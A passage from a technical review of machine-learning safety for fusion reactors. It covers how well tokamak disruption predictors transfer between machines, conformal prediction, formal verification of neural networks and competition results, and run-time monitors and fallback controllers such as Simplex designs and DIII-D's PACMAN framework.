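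### Moving a predictor to another machine

All of those results come from networks trained and tested on the same tokamak. ITER will need protection before it has disruption data of its own. According to Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025), ITER's first research phase includes operation at 15 million amperes and the commissioning of disruption mitigation. They therefore ask for predictors that work across tokamaks with minimal retraining.

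Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, tried to transfer a disruption-prediction network from EAST to J-TEXT without training it on any J-TEXT disruptions. EAST's plasma is nearly twice as wide as J-TEXT's, and its pulses last about ten seconds, compared with less than one at J-TEXT. They simulated J-TEXT plasmas, some disrupting and some stable, and calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have recorded. They did this at 12 positions around the ring to get more examples from each simulation. The simulated signals were unrealistically clean, so they adjusted the strength of each frequency to match real EAST signals while keeping the simulated timing.

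They then tested four versions of the network on 1,596 real J-TEXT pulses, of which 296 disrupted.

| Training | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST disruption data only | 99% | 91% | 26% |
| With pre-training on a large archive of EAST signals | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With simulated J-TEXT signals added | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With adjusted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% |

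Liu and colleagues present the rise in accuracy from 50 to 57 percent as the main result, and their abstract calls it an improvement in the "accurate early warning rate". But the detection rate fell by ten percentage points, and the false alarm rate fell by eleven. Raising the alarm threshold on the old network might have had a similar effect. With 1,300 normal pulses in the test, a predictor that never gave an alarm would have been 81 percent accurate. On EAST, the pre-trained network had detected 91 percent of disruptions and given false alarms in 9 percent of normal pulses.

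The method also may not be entirely "experiment-free". One step matches the network's internal features to those of experimental data from the target machine, which seems to require real J-TEXT recordings, even if the disruptions in them are unlabelled. ITER would not have such recordings before its first plasma. Liu and colleagues attribute the modest results mainly to the computational demands of simulation, which limited how many plasmas they could generate, and they plan to add more kinds of instability.

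Other groups have allowed the predictor some data from the new machine. Liu and colleagues describe work that transfers a predictor from a machine's low-performance pulses to its high-performance ones. They also describe work that builds known physics into the input signals so that the network needs fewer pulses from the new machine. The first approach would suit ITER's gradual increase in current, although the pulses for which prediction matters most would still be the least like earlier ones.

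### Calibrated probabilities and unfamiliar plasmas

If a predictor can't be right everywhere, it helps to know when to distrust it. The simplest check is calibration, which means grouping pulses with similar predicted risk and comparing that risk with the fraction that disrupted. This takes a lot of data. If 50 pulses each have a predicted risk of 20 percent, anything from about 5 to 15 disruptions is compatible with good calibration. Good calibration also isn't enough, because a predictor that gave every pulse the machine's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which pulses were more likely to disrupt.

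Some predictors output scores that look like probabilities but aren't. For example, a model trained on the smoothed label in the time-horizon study produces a score between the risk of a disruption within the shorter time and the risk within the longer one. Engineers can use this score to rank plasmas and set a threshold, but a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 percent risk of disruption within any particular time.

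Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR*, argue that conventional networks are overconfident because they can't adequately express uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of one fixed value, so developers can draw many slightly different networks from it and compare their answers. If the answers disagree widely, the control system can treat the prediction as doubtful. Kim and colleagues use this to reduce false alarms. However, all the sampled networks learned from the same pulses and share the same assumptions, so they may all agree on the wrong answer if, for example, a replaced coil reads 10 percent low.

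Novelty detection instead measures how much an input differs from the training data. It commonly uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal pulses rebuilds similar pulses well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that a pulse is unlike the training data. The method suits a new machine, which has normal pulses before it has many disruptions, and *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) proposes using it from the first pulse. Liu and colleagues describe a framework of this kind that keeps retraining as pulses accumulate.

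However, the detector may give an alarm for a stable pulse when physicists try a new plasma shape, because unfamiliar readings are not always dangerous. A disruption can also develop from readings that all look ordinary, especially if the detector lacks the relevant sensor. The EXL-50U predictor, for instance, had no live signal for locked modes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any predictor's scores into a statement with a guaranteed error rate. It needs *n* labelled cases that played no part in training, and a measure of how badly each possible answer fits a case. The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate α and calculates the misfit of the true answer for each of the *n* cases. The cut-off *q* is the misfit in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when they are sorted from smallest to largest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case *x*, the method returns every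 answer *y* whose misfit is no greater than *q*:

C(*x*) = {*y* : misfit(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*}

C(*x*) is guaranteed to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the set contains both "disruption" and "no disruption", the prediction is inconclusive at that error rate.

This overall guarantee is too weak for a disruption alarm, because a method that always predicted "no disruption" could satisfy it when disruptions are rare. The engineer should therefore apply the procedure to disruptive pulses alone. Suppose the engineer has 99 of them and records the highest risk score that each reached before the deadline. To allow a 5 percent miss rate, the engineer sets the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new disruption is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of falling in the lowest five and being missed. The guarantee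 does not cover false alarms, and if some disruptions produce low scores, the threshold may be so low that most normal pulses exceed it.

By the same reasoning, 99 disruptions are enough for a 1 percent miss rate, with the threshold at the lowest score. This is fewer than the 299 required earlier because the conformal guarantee covers only the average miss rate over all the sets of 99 disruptions the team might have collected. For the particular set it did collect, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the true miss rate is above 1 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the team again needs 299 disruptions.

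The guarantee holds for any predictor, however poor, and for any distribution of plasmas, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new pulses would be equally probable in any order. This is a weaker condition than independence, but tokamak data can easily violate it. Ten-millisecond slices of one pulse are not exchangeable with slices of a new pulse, so the team has to count whole pulses. Pulses from before and after a heating upgrade are not exchangeable either. If the upgrade makes disruptions develop faster, the predictor's scores for them before the deadline will be lower, and more than 5 percent of disruptions may fall below the old threshold.

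Distribution shift weakens the other methods for the same reason, since engineers use past pulses to estimate how often a 20 percent risk comes true, how much sampled networks should disagree, and how large a reconstruction error is normal. If the team knows how the mix of plasmas has changed, it can give more weight to the old pulses that resemble the new ones. This works only if such pulses exist and the same signals are still followed by disruptions equally often. Another method adjusts the threshold after each error, lowering it when the predictor misses a disruption. A small tokamak can withstand the errors this method learns from, but in ITER at full current, each one could be an unmitigated disruption.

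## Formal verification of neural networks

No team can run enough tests to show that a failure rate is as low as one in a billion. With formal verification, engineers instead prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds if the mix of inputs changes, as long as they all stay in the set.

Given a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, the basic problem is to show that

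*x* ∈ *X* ⟹ *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*

In the plasma example, *X* could contain every combination of sensor readings within 2 percent of those from one recorded instability, and *Y* every risk score above the alarm threshold. A proof would mean that no combination of sensor errors of up to 2 percent could push the score below the threshold, whereas a million random tests might miss a harmful combination. But the proof would cover only readings close to those from one recorded pulse. Nobody can write down the set of all unstable plasmas, so the proof could not be extended to cover them all.

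### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.5.

The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. Subtracting the smallest possible second term from the largest possible first term gives *y* ≤ 1, which is true but too weak. The first term equals 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and the second term is then also 1. The interval method misses this because it bounds each term separately, ignoring that both depend on the same inputs.

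Linear bounds retain part of it. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, the straight line through its two end points. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so its ReLU has no effect. Together these facts give

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = 0.5 − 0.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ ≤ 0.5

This is just enough for the proof, but it would not be enough if the engineer needed *y* ≤ 0.4. Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, in which a tool carries bounds through the network one layer at a time.

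Splitting the problem by the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ gives the exact upper bound. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = −2*x*₂. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first term is zero and *y* = −(*x*₁ + *x*₂). Neither expression can be positive, so *y* ≤ 0 everywhere. This bound is tight because *y* = 0 whenever *x*₂ = 0.

Branch and bound automates this. The tool calculates bounds for the whole set, and if they are inconclusive, it splits the set and calculates bounds for each part. It can also split the inputs. Cutting the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares lets plain intervals prove *y* ≤ 0.5. However, for the small squares along the edge where *x*₂ = 0, the interval bound always equals their side length, so no finite number of squares would prove *y* ≤ 0.

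Each ReLU whose input has an undecided sign can double the number of cases, so 20 of them could produce more than a million. Good bounds reduce the work by fixing many signs in advance, as they did here for *x*₁ + *x*₂.

### Solvers, soundness and completeness

Engineers can also translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. To represent *a* = ReLU(*z*) for *z* between −1 and 1, they add a variable *δ* that must be 0 or 1, and require

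*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *z*, *a* ≤ *δ*, *a* ≤ *z* + 1 − *δ*

Setting *δ* = 1 forces *a* = *z*, and setting *δ* = 0 forces *a* = 0. The engineer then asks the solver for an input with *y* > 0.5. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time and memory. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, because loose bounds can fail to settle whether a property holds. Branch and bound over the signs of the ReLU inputs can make the method complete, as can encoding the network for a solver. A safety case depends on soundness because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may only waste the engineer's time.

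Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast general method of finding one could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. One of these is 3-SAT, a logic problem about satisfying many short conditions at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems made by converting 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks.

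No one knows whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a power of the problem's size, so NP-completeness doesn't imply that verification must take exponential time.

### Networks in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes its next input, so checking one output at a time isn't enough. Suppose *x* measures how far a plasma has drifted from the centre of its vessel. Without control, the drift grows by 20 percent at each step. The controller adds a correction *u*, so the next drift is 1.2*x* + *u*. If a network has learned the correction *u* = −0.7*x*, the drift halves at each step.

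The reachable set after *t* steps contains every state the system could be in at that time, given its possible starting states. If none of the sets up to step *k* contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for *k* steps. Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute larger sets guaranteed to contain them.

The excess can grow quickly. If the drift starts between −1 and 1, the term 1.2*x* lies within ±1.2 and the correction within ±0.7. A tool that treated them as independent would bound the next drift by ±1.9. After ten steps its bound would exceed 600, while the real drift would be below 0.001. Better tools track how the correction depends on the drift, and may also split the starting set into smaller parts.

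To prove that a system will always stay safe, engineers look for a certificate, a function whose properties over one step imply safety at all later steps. Let *F*(*x*) be the state that follows *x*.

A Lyapunov function *V* proves that the system settles at a target state. If the target is 0, and the system stays there once it arrives, the conditions are

*V*(0) = 0, *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other *x*, and *V*(*F*(*x*)) < *V*(*x*) for every *x* ≠ 0 with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c*

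If *V* and *F* are continuous and the region where *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is closed and bounded, every run that starts in the region stays there and approaches the target. In the drift example, *V*(*x*) = *x*² works because halving the drift reduces its square to a quarter.

A barrier certificate *B* proves only that the system never enters an unsafe state. It requires

*B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state, *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state, and *B*(*F*(*x*)) ≤ 0 whenever *B*(*x*) ≤ 0

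If the drift starts between −1 and 1 and the plasma touches the wall at ±2, then *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 meets all three conditions.

Because these conditions concern a single step, an ordinary network verifier can check them if engineers write the controller, the certificate and the equations of the plant (the machine under control) as one network. Finding a certificate is often harder than checking it. One approach is to train another network as a candidate and then try to prove that it meets the conditions. Six of the 12 trained safety certificates for control tasks in VNN-COMP's set were valid, and three tools reached a verdict on all 12.

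### CERN's specification pipeline

CERN is studying neural networks for tasks such as steering beams and regulating cooling towers. Fernandez Adiego (2024) warns in *Towards safe and reliable Neural Networks controllers* that unexpected behaviour in a critical system could stop an accelerator, damage expensive equipment or endanger staff. CERN already applies formal methods to conventional industrial control programs, so extending them to neural networks was a natural step.

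In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), Fink, Adiego and colleagues review how this could be done. They stress that specialists describe correct behaviour in different languages. Control engineers speak of convergence and stability, safety engineers of risks and mitigation, and computer scientists of temporal logic formulas, which state what must hold at every moment or eventually. Each available tool tends to support only the language of the field it came from.

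The review sets out a specification pipeline, based on standards that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. A safety engineer first derives a requirement from a risk analysis. A control engineer turns it into a concrete condition, such as keeping a temperature within safe bounds. A formal methods expert then writes this as a property that a tool can check. If verification fails, the team refines the specification or the system and tries again. If it succeeds, the team deploys the system and monitors it. Fink and colleagues hope that safety and control engineers will eventually be able to use verification tools without a formal methods expert.

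They compare the main methods as follows.

| Method | What it can establish | Ability to handle large networks | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagating sets through the network | Counterexamples and some proofs | Good | No |
| Solver encodings | Counterexamples and proofs | Poor | No |
| Searching for counterexamples | Counterexamples only | Very good | No |
| Propagating sets over *k* steps | Counterexamples and some proofs | Moderate | Usually for a limited time |
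| Lyapunov and barrier functions | Counterexamples and some proofs | Moderate | Yes |
| Model checking | Counterexamples and proofs | Very poor | Yes |

Model checking uses general-purpose tools to explore a system's possible states. It can examine the code that will run on the final computer, so it can find errors that a conversion tool introduced. But Fink and colleagues found it unsuitable for deep networks because they create too many states and too much arithmetic. The strongest current tools combine several methods.

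Their example comes from earlier CERN work on a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider. The engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever run the fan within a certain range of speeds. The basic verification problem is about all inputs, but this question is about whether any input produces such a speed. They therefore reversed it, letting *X* be every possible input and *Y* every output with a fan speed outside the range. If the tool proves this property, the network can never use those speeds, whereas a counterexample is an input for which it does.

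In this case a counterexample is a good result, so someone could easily misread it. It offers only limited reassurance, because the tool might have found a combination of temperatures that never occurs in the tower. Even a realistic input would not show that the fan reaches the right speed when the water is hot. The engineers would need to check separate properties to answer those questions.

### A plasma-equilibrium network in Marabou

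Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025), in *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, tried formal verification on a fusion model. The Grad–Shafranov equation describes the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic force in a tokamak. They trained networks to solve it by penalising outputs that violated the equation, then checked one network with the verifier Marabou. This network took a position in the plasma's cross-section and a few numbers describing the plasma's shape and pressure, and calculated the magnetic flux at that position. It had three hidden layers of 20 nodes each and used the smooth activation function tanh instead of ReLU, because the equation requires second derivatives.

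The queries concerned the magnetic axis, the centre of the nested magnetic surfaces, where the flux has its most extreme value. Rizqan and colleagues first used Marabou to search for a point that matched the expected flux for one plasma shape. Searching the whole area at once took 17,642 seconds, or almost five hours. Splitting the area into eight strips cut the total to 2,678 seconds, nearly all of which was spent on the strip that contained the answer.

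The two searches returned different points, less than 0.001 apart. Rizqan and colleagues attribute the difference to floating-point rounding errors. But they also allowed the flux to differ from the target by 0.001, and many points should match within that tolerance. According to the equation, the flux changes by less than 0.001 within 0.04 of the axis, so the neighbouring strips should also have contained matches, yet Marabou found none there. The target may have been slightly beyond any value the network produces, or the tolerance may have been tighter than stated.

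The second test varied the plasma's elongation (its height relative to its width) from 1 to 3, divided into small intervals. In each interval, Marabou searched for a point away from the expected axis with a flux at least as extreme as the axis value. It found none, and the searches took about two minutes in total. For elongations from 4.0 to 4.5, outside the training range, it found counterexamples in all five intervals tested. The network's plotted surfaces were also visibly wrong there, so the ordinary accuracy check gave the same result as the verifier.

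The positive result is limited because Rizqan and colleagues obtained the axis value for each range by fitting a straight line to the network's own outputs. The test therefore checks where the network places the axis but not whether its flux there is correct. The search zones also leave a gap just below the expected axis, between −0.05 and −0.02 on the vertical scale, where the test would miss a misplaced axis. The paper reports 120 queries, although 20 ranges and four zones make 80.

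Rounding caused difficulties throughout. Converting the network to a standard file format changed its outputs by about 10⁻⁸ at 32-bit precision, and loading it into Marabou changed them again by about the same amount. The tolerance of 0.001 is much larger than these differences, but it is about 2.6 percent of the flux at the axis, which may be too coarse for some control tasks.

Rizqan and colleagues also used simple physics. They assumed that pressure and current follow convenient mathematical profiles, fixed every shape parameter except elongation, and set the pressure parameter to zero, which removes the pressure term from the equation. They trained the network on equations instead of sensor readings, and nobody has used it to control a plasma. The study shows that a general-purpose tool can be used to answer precise questions about a small equilibrium model. A network for a control room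 would need the missing physics, a proof over several shape parameters at once, and inputs from real sensors.

### How far current tools reach

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks in isolation, giving each tool the same problems and a time limit. In 2026, 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including all 18 on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Three tools solved all 186 problems on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished.

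The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. On transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems. Transformers, which let every part of an input influence every other part, use operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed these problems, had also removed the easy cases. The overall success rate of 94 percent therefore depends on which problems people submitted, and many of those concern only small changes to a single image.

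Splitting contributes a great deal to proving properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, completed 544 proofs, while the winner completed 1,982. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, with SuperSimple finding 1,007 and the winner 1,182.

The verifiers themselves can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. A late bug caused 955 of these failures in one tool, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. The winner had one failure, in a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because a false proof is usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample.

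ACT, which finished tenth overall, classified all 200 transformer problems as safe. This may be a real advance, but a faulty tool that labeled every problem safe could have achieved the same score, because the designers of the set had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want solvers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would be much better evidence for a safety case than a tool's result alone.

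The competition also had to deal with rounding, because many verifiers use exact arithmetic while computers round their calculations. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules required a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample with an output error of up to 0.0001 earned credit but could not overturn another tool's proof. Rounding also means that a proof about the original network doesn't automatically cover a lower-precision version on the control computer.

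Verification of feedback loops is less advanced. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 control problems. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Each of the four tools took less than four seconds to prove that a car with a learned cruise controller would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front began to brake.

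No tool solved the spacecraft-docking problem in full, even though its controller has only two hidden layers. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs looked stable, but one tool's reachable sets grew too large to be useful. Another tool produced a proof, but only for half the original range of starting velocities.

The choice of training method can make a neural network easier to verify. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained by standard methods and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of uncertain states. A laboratory that wants a proof should therefore plan for verification before training begins.

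### An AI-written verifier and the code around a network

AI is speeding up work on verification. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a verification tool, in two months. Vibecheck finished second in VNN-COMP. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

Formal methods also work on the conventional code that surrounds a network in a control system. A program reads the sensors, converts units, counts three consecutive scores above the threshold and sends the command to the mirror. Proofs could rule out many faults in that program but would not show that the network's scores are right, because the network can miss an instability even when the surrounding code works as written.

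### When the specification or the plant model is wrong

Critics of formal verification object that a proof is only as good as its specification and plant model. One clear example comes from the ARCH-COMP results, in which a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the network met the specification. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled the network as updating continuously and found that the pendulum failed to reach the required range in time. The network was the same in both cases, and only the timing assumption differed.

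In another problem, a network advises a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved the advice safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Two of the tools also checked the worst permitted choice, and both found a violation. A safety case that cited only the proofs would therefore assume that pilots always choose the middle acceleration.

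The plant model can also be an approximation. VNN-COMP includes 80 problems about the stability of a simplified drone, which replace the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. Two tools solved all 80, but a proof about this network applies to a real drone only if someone also accounts for the difference between the network and the drone.

A bad specification can undermine tests as well as proofs. For example, two collisions counted as passes in SMIRK's driving tests. But testing on the real machine can reveal errors in the model that a proof relies on. If a coil responds more slowly than the equations predict, an experiment may show this, whereas a proof from those equations can't.

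Engineers can reduce their dependence on the model by proving the property for a range of plants. In the drift example, the controller still works if the uncontrolled drift grows by less than 70 percent per step. If measured growth always lies between 10 and 40 percent, the proof has a comfortable margin. At 80 percent, the drift would grow by 10 percent per step despite the controller, and the original proof would not apply. Run-time monitors can check whether the machine stays within the proven range.

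Verification replaces uncertainty about what millions of parameters might do with uncertainty about a few physical quantities, which engineers can often measure. It works best where the physics is well understood, such as the response of a magnet coil or a cooling circuit. Plasma disruptions are not well understood, so proofs about a disruption alarm will probably cover only recorded pulses with sensor errors added. Engineers would still have to measure the alarm's miss rate by testing it on new pulses.

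## Limits, monitors and fallback controllers at run time

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out every dangerous command from a network that controls a plasma. With run-time assurance, engineers also check the commands while the machine runs, and limit or replace any that fail the check. Much of the safety argument then depends on the parts that do the checking, which can be far simpler than the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to verify those parts again when they change the main controller. A retrained network would still need new performance tests, but the argument that it can't push the machine past a limit could stay the same.

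### The Simplex design

The classic design for a fallback controller is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule transfers control to a simpler, trusted controller before the state becomes dangerous.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a simple controller backing up a complex one. Its normal flight-control software is complex and specific to the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The monitor in such a design only has to reject commands that could take the machine beyond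 what the simple controller can handle. It doesn't have to judge whether a command is correct, which is often impossible.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback can also be much less capable than the controller it replaces. On a tokamak, a neural network might hold the plasma at high pressure, while the fallback can only lower the pressure.

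Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small system of this kind, in which a neural network balances an upright pendulum. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the fallback controller run under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated parts) keeps the two operating systems apart. Only the real-time side can read the sensors or drive the motor, so a crash or a cyberattack on the Linux side can't move the pendulum directly.

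### Switching while recovery is still possible

A machine can still be within its limits when nothing can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check that the machine stays in a smaller set of states, those from which the fallback controller can still keep it within its limits.

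Without control, the drifting plasma from the previous section gets 20 percent further from the centre at each step, and it touches the wall at a distance of 2. Suppose the magnet coil can push it back by at most 0.3 per step. From a distance *x*, the best possible next position is 1.2*x* − 0.3, which is further out than *x* whenever *x* is more than 1.5. A plasma at 1.6 hasn't touched the wall, but it will move to 1.62, then 1.644, and hit the wall on the ninth step, even if the coil pushes back at full strength at every step.

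The switch has to come before 1.5, and how much earlier depends on what the network could do before then. If it wrongly pushed outwards at full strength from 1.4, the plasma would be at 1.98 one step later. The monitor could calculate where each command leads and reject any that would take the plasma past 1.5. Or it could switch as soon as the distance exceeds 1.0, whatever the command, because that is the furthest point from which even the worst command leaves the plasma recoverable. Checking each command lets the network stay in control beyond 1.0, but it relies on an accurate model of the plasma.

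Nesti and colleagues estimated the region from which their pendulum could recover, but monitored only its current state. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left this out because computing limits were tight and their estimate of the region was very cautious. They never saw the pendulum escape because of this omission, but their experiments don't guarantee that it can't.

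A cautious estimate will often make the monitor switch when it doesn't need to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce unnecessary switching by working out the region for current conditions while the machine runs, and by choosing among several fallback controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use run-time checks instead of requiring advance proof that the fallback is safe, so even the fallback can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in designs of this kind, the computer always keeps the last recovery plan that passed its checks, and follows it if the fallback fails to find a new one. For a plasma, those checks would need a model that is accurate near instability and fast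 enough to run within each control cycle.

Tokamaks also lack an obvious safe action. A car can brake to a stop and stay there, but a tokamak has to lower the plasma current gradually. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) notes that this typically brings the plasma closer to several kinds of instability.

*Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes a supervisor on TCV, a Swiss tokamak, that chooses among normal operation, recovery, a backup plan, a soft shutdown and disruption mitigation. In one test, researchers slowly pushed a plasma towards its density limit. As it got closer, the supervisor switched to recovery, with maximum heating and a constant gas flow. It was set to start a soft shutdown closer still to the limit, but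 the plasma disrupted before reaching that threshold. The experiment was meant to approach the limit for physics studies, so it isn't a fair measure of how well recovery works. It does show that the shutdown threshold was set too close to the limit for a shutdown to help.

### A filter that adjusts the command

A safety filter doesn't hand control to another controller. It changes the requested command as little as possible to keep the machine within its limit. Suppose *x* must stay below 10, and each command *u* changes it directly:

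*x*′ = *x* + *u*

The margin is *h*(*x*) = 10 − *x*. The filter allows each step to use up at most half of it:

*h*(*x*′) ≥ ½ *h*(*x*), which means *u* ≤ (10 − *x*)/2

At *x* = 9, the margin is 1, so *u* can be at most 0.5. If the network requests 2, the filter sends 0.5, and *x* becomes 9.5 instead of 11. If the network keeps requesting 2, the next commands are 0.25 and 0.125, and *x* approaches 10 without reaching it. At *x* = 2, the filter allows anything up to 4, so the same request passes unchanged.

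In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) prove the general rule, in which the fraction can be any number between 0 and 1. The margin works like a barrier certificate, except that it restricts commands during operation. The definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also requires that a permitted command exist in every safe state. In the drift example, the limit therefore has to be 1.5. A filter with its limit at the wall would fail because at 1.6 no command the coil can deliver prevents a collision.

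Delay can also make the filter fail. Suppose each command takes effect one step late, and the network again requests 2 at every step from *x* = 9. The filter sends 0.5, reads an unchanged 9, and sends another 0.5. By the time both have taken effect, *x* is at 10 and a command of 0.25 is still pending, so *x* reaches 10.25. Paredes Salazar and colleagues deal with this by predicting several steps ahead. In their simulation with a one-step delay, the limits held as long as the prediction reached further ahead than the delay. They also warn that a limit can be broken between two samples, when nothing is checked.

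Specialists disagree about whether filters or switching between controllers gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can cause chatter, a rapid alternation of commands that wears out equipment, and that filters avoid this problem. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. They can both be right, because a filter that acts only at fixed intervals may make abrupt corrections near the limit. Nesti and colleagues limit chatter in their switching design by setting two thresholds. Their monitor calculates an instability index, switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and returns control to the network only when the index falls to 0.1.

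### PACMAN, block by block

Most machine-learning tools for fusion machines have been stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is a framework for running many such tools together on the DIII-D tokamak. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes the framework's four blocks, through which data flow in only one direction.

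The input block collects processed measurements from other programs and checks them for errors. Such errors include a plasma shape calculation that did not converge, a temperature at or below zero, and a reading that is too old. The block passes any error to the later blocks and reports it to the control room.

The model block runs the networks. Each network prepares its own inputs and runs only if the inputs it needs have passed their checks. The networks can't exchange data, so future versions could run them all in parallel.

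The controller block turns predictions into requests. One controller redirects a microwave source when the predicted chance of an instability exceeds 10 percent, and another source when it exceeds 20 percent. A controller calculates no command if any of its inputs has an error. Controllers can't communicate with each other, so two of them may request different settings for the same equipment.

The output block checks for such conflicts. When it finds one, it sends neither command and alerts the operators. It then applies clamps (fixed minimums and maximums) to gas valve voltages, heating power, mirror angles and coil currents, and passes the result to lower-level programs that operate the hardware.

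Hale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, makes the output stage sound more capable than it is by saying that it "resolves conflicts between controllers". The developers call the current approach naive and suggest that one controller could in future set a base level while another makes small corrections to it.

PACMAN's developers also concede that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". If the temperature measurement fails while an instability is growing, the controller that should redirect the microwaves calculates nothing, just when it is needed. Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, is also designed not to act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. But the aircraft usually has an alert pilot who can still pull up, whereas nobody in a tokamak control room can take over within a few milliseconds. The developers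 suggest adding default actions, such as a planned shutdown of the plasma. A planned shutdown would bring PACMAN closer to Simplex, provided that someone had shown that it works from the states in which it would start.

### What a clamp leaves out

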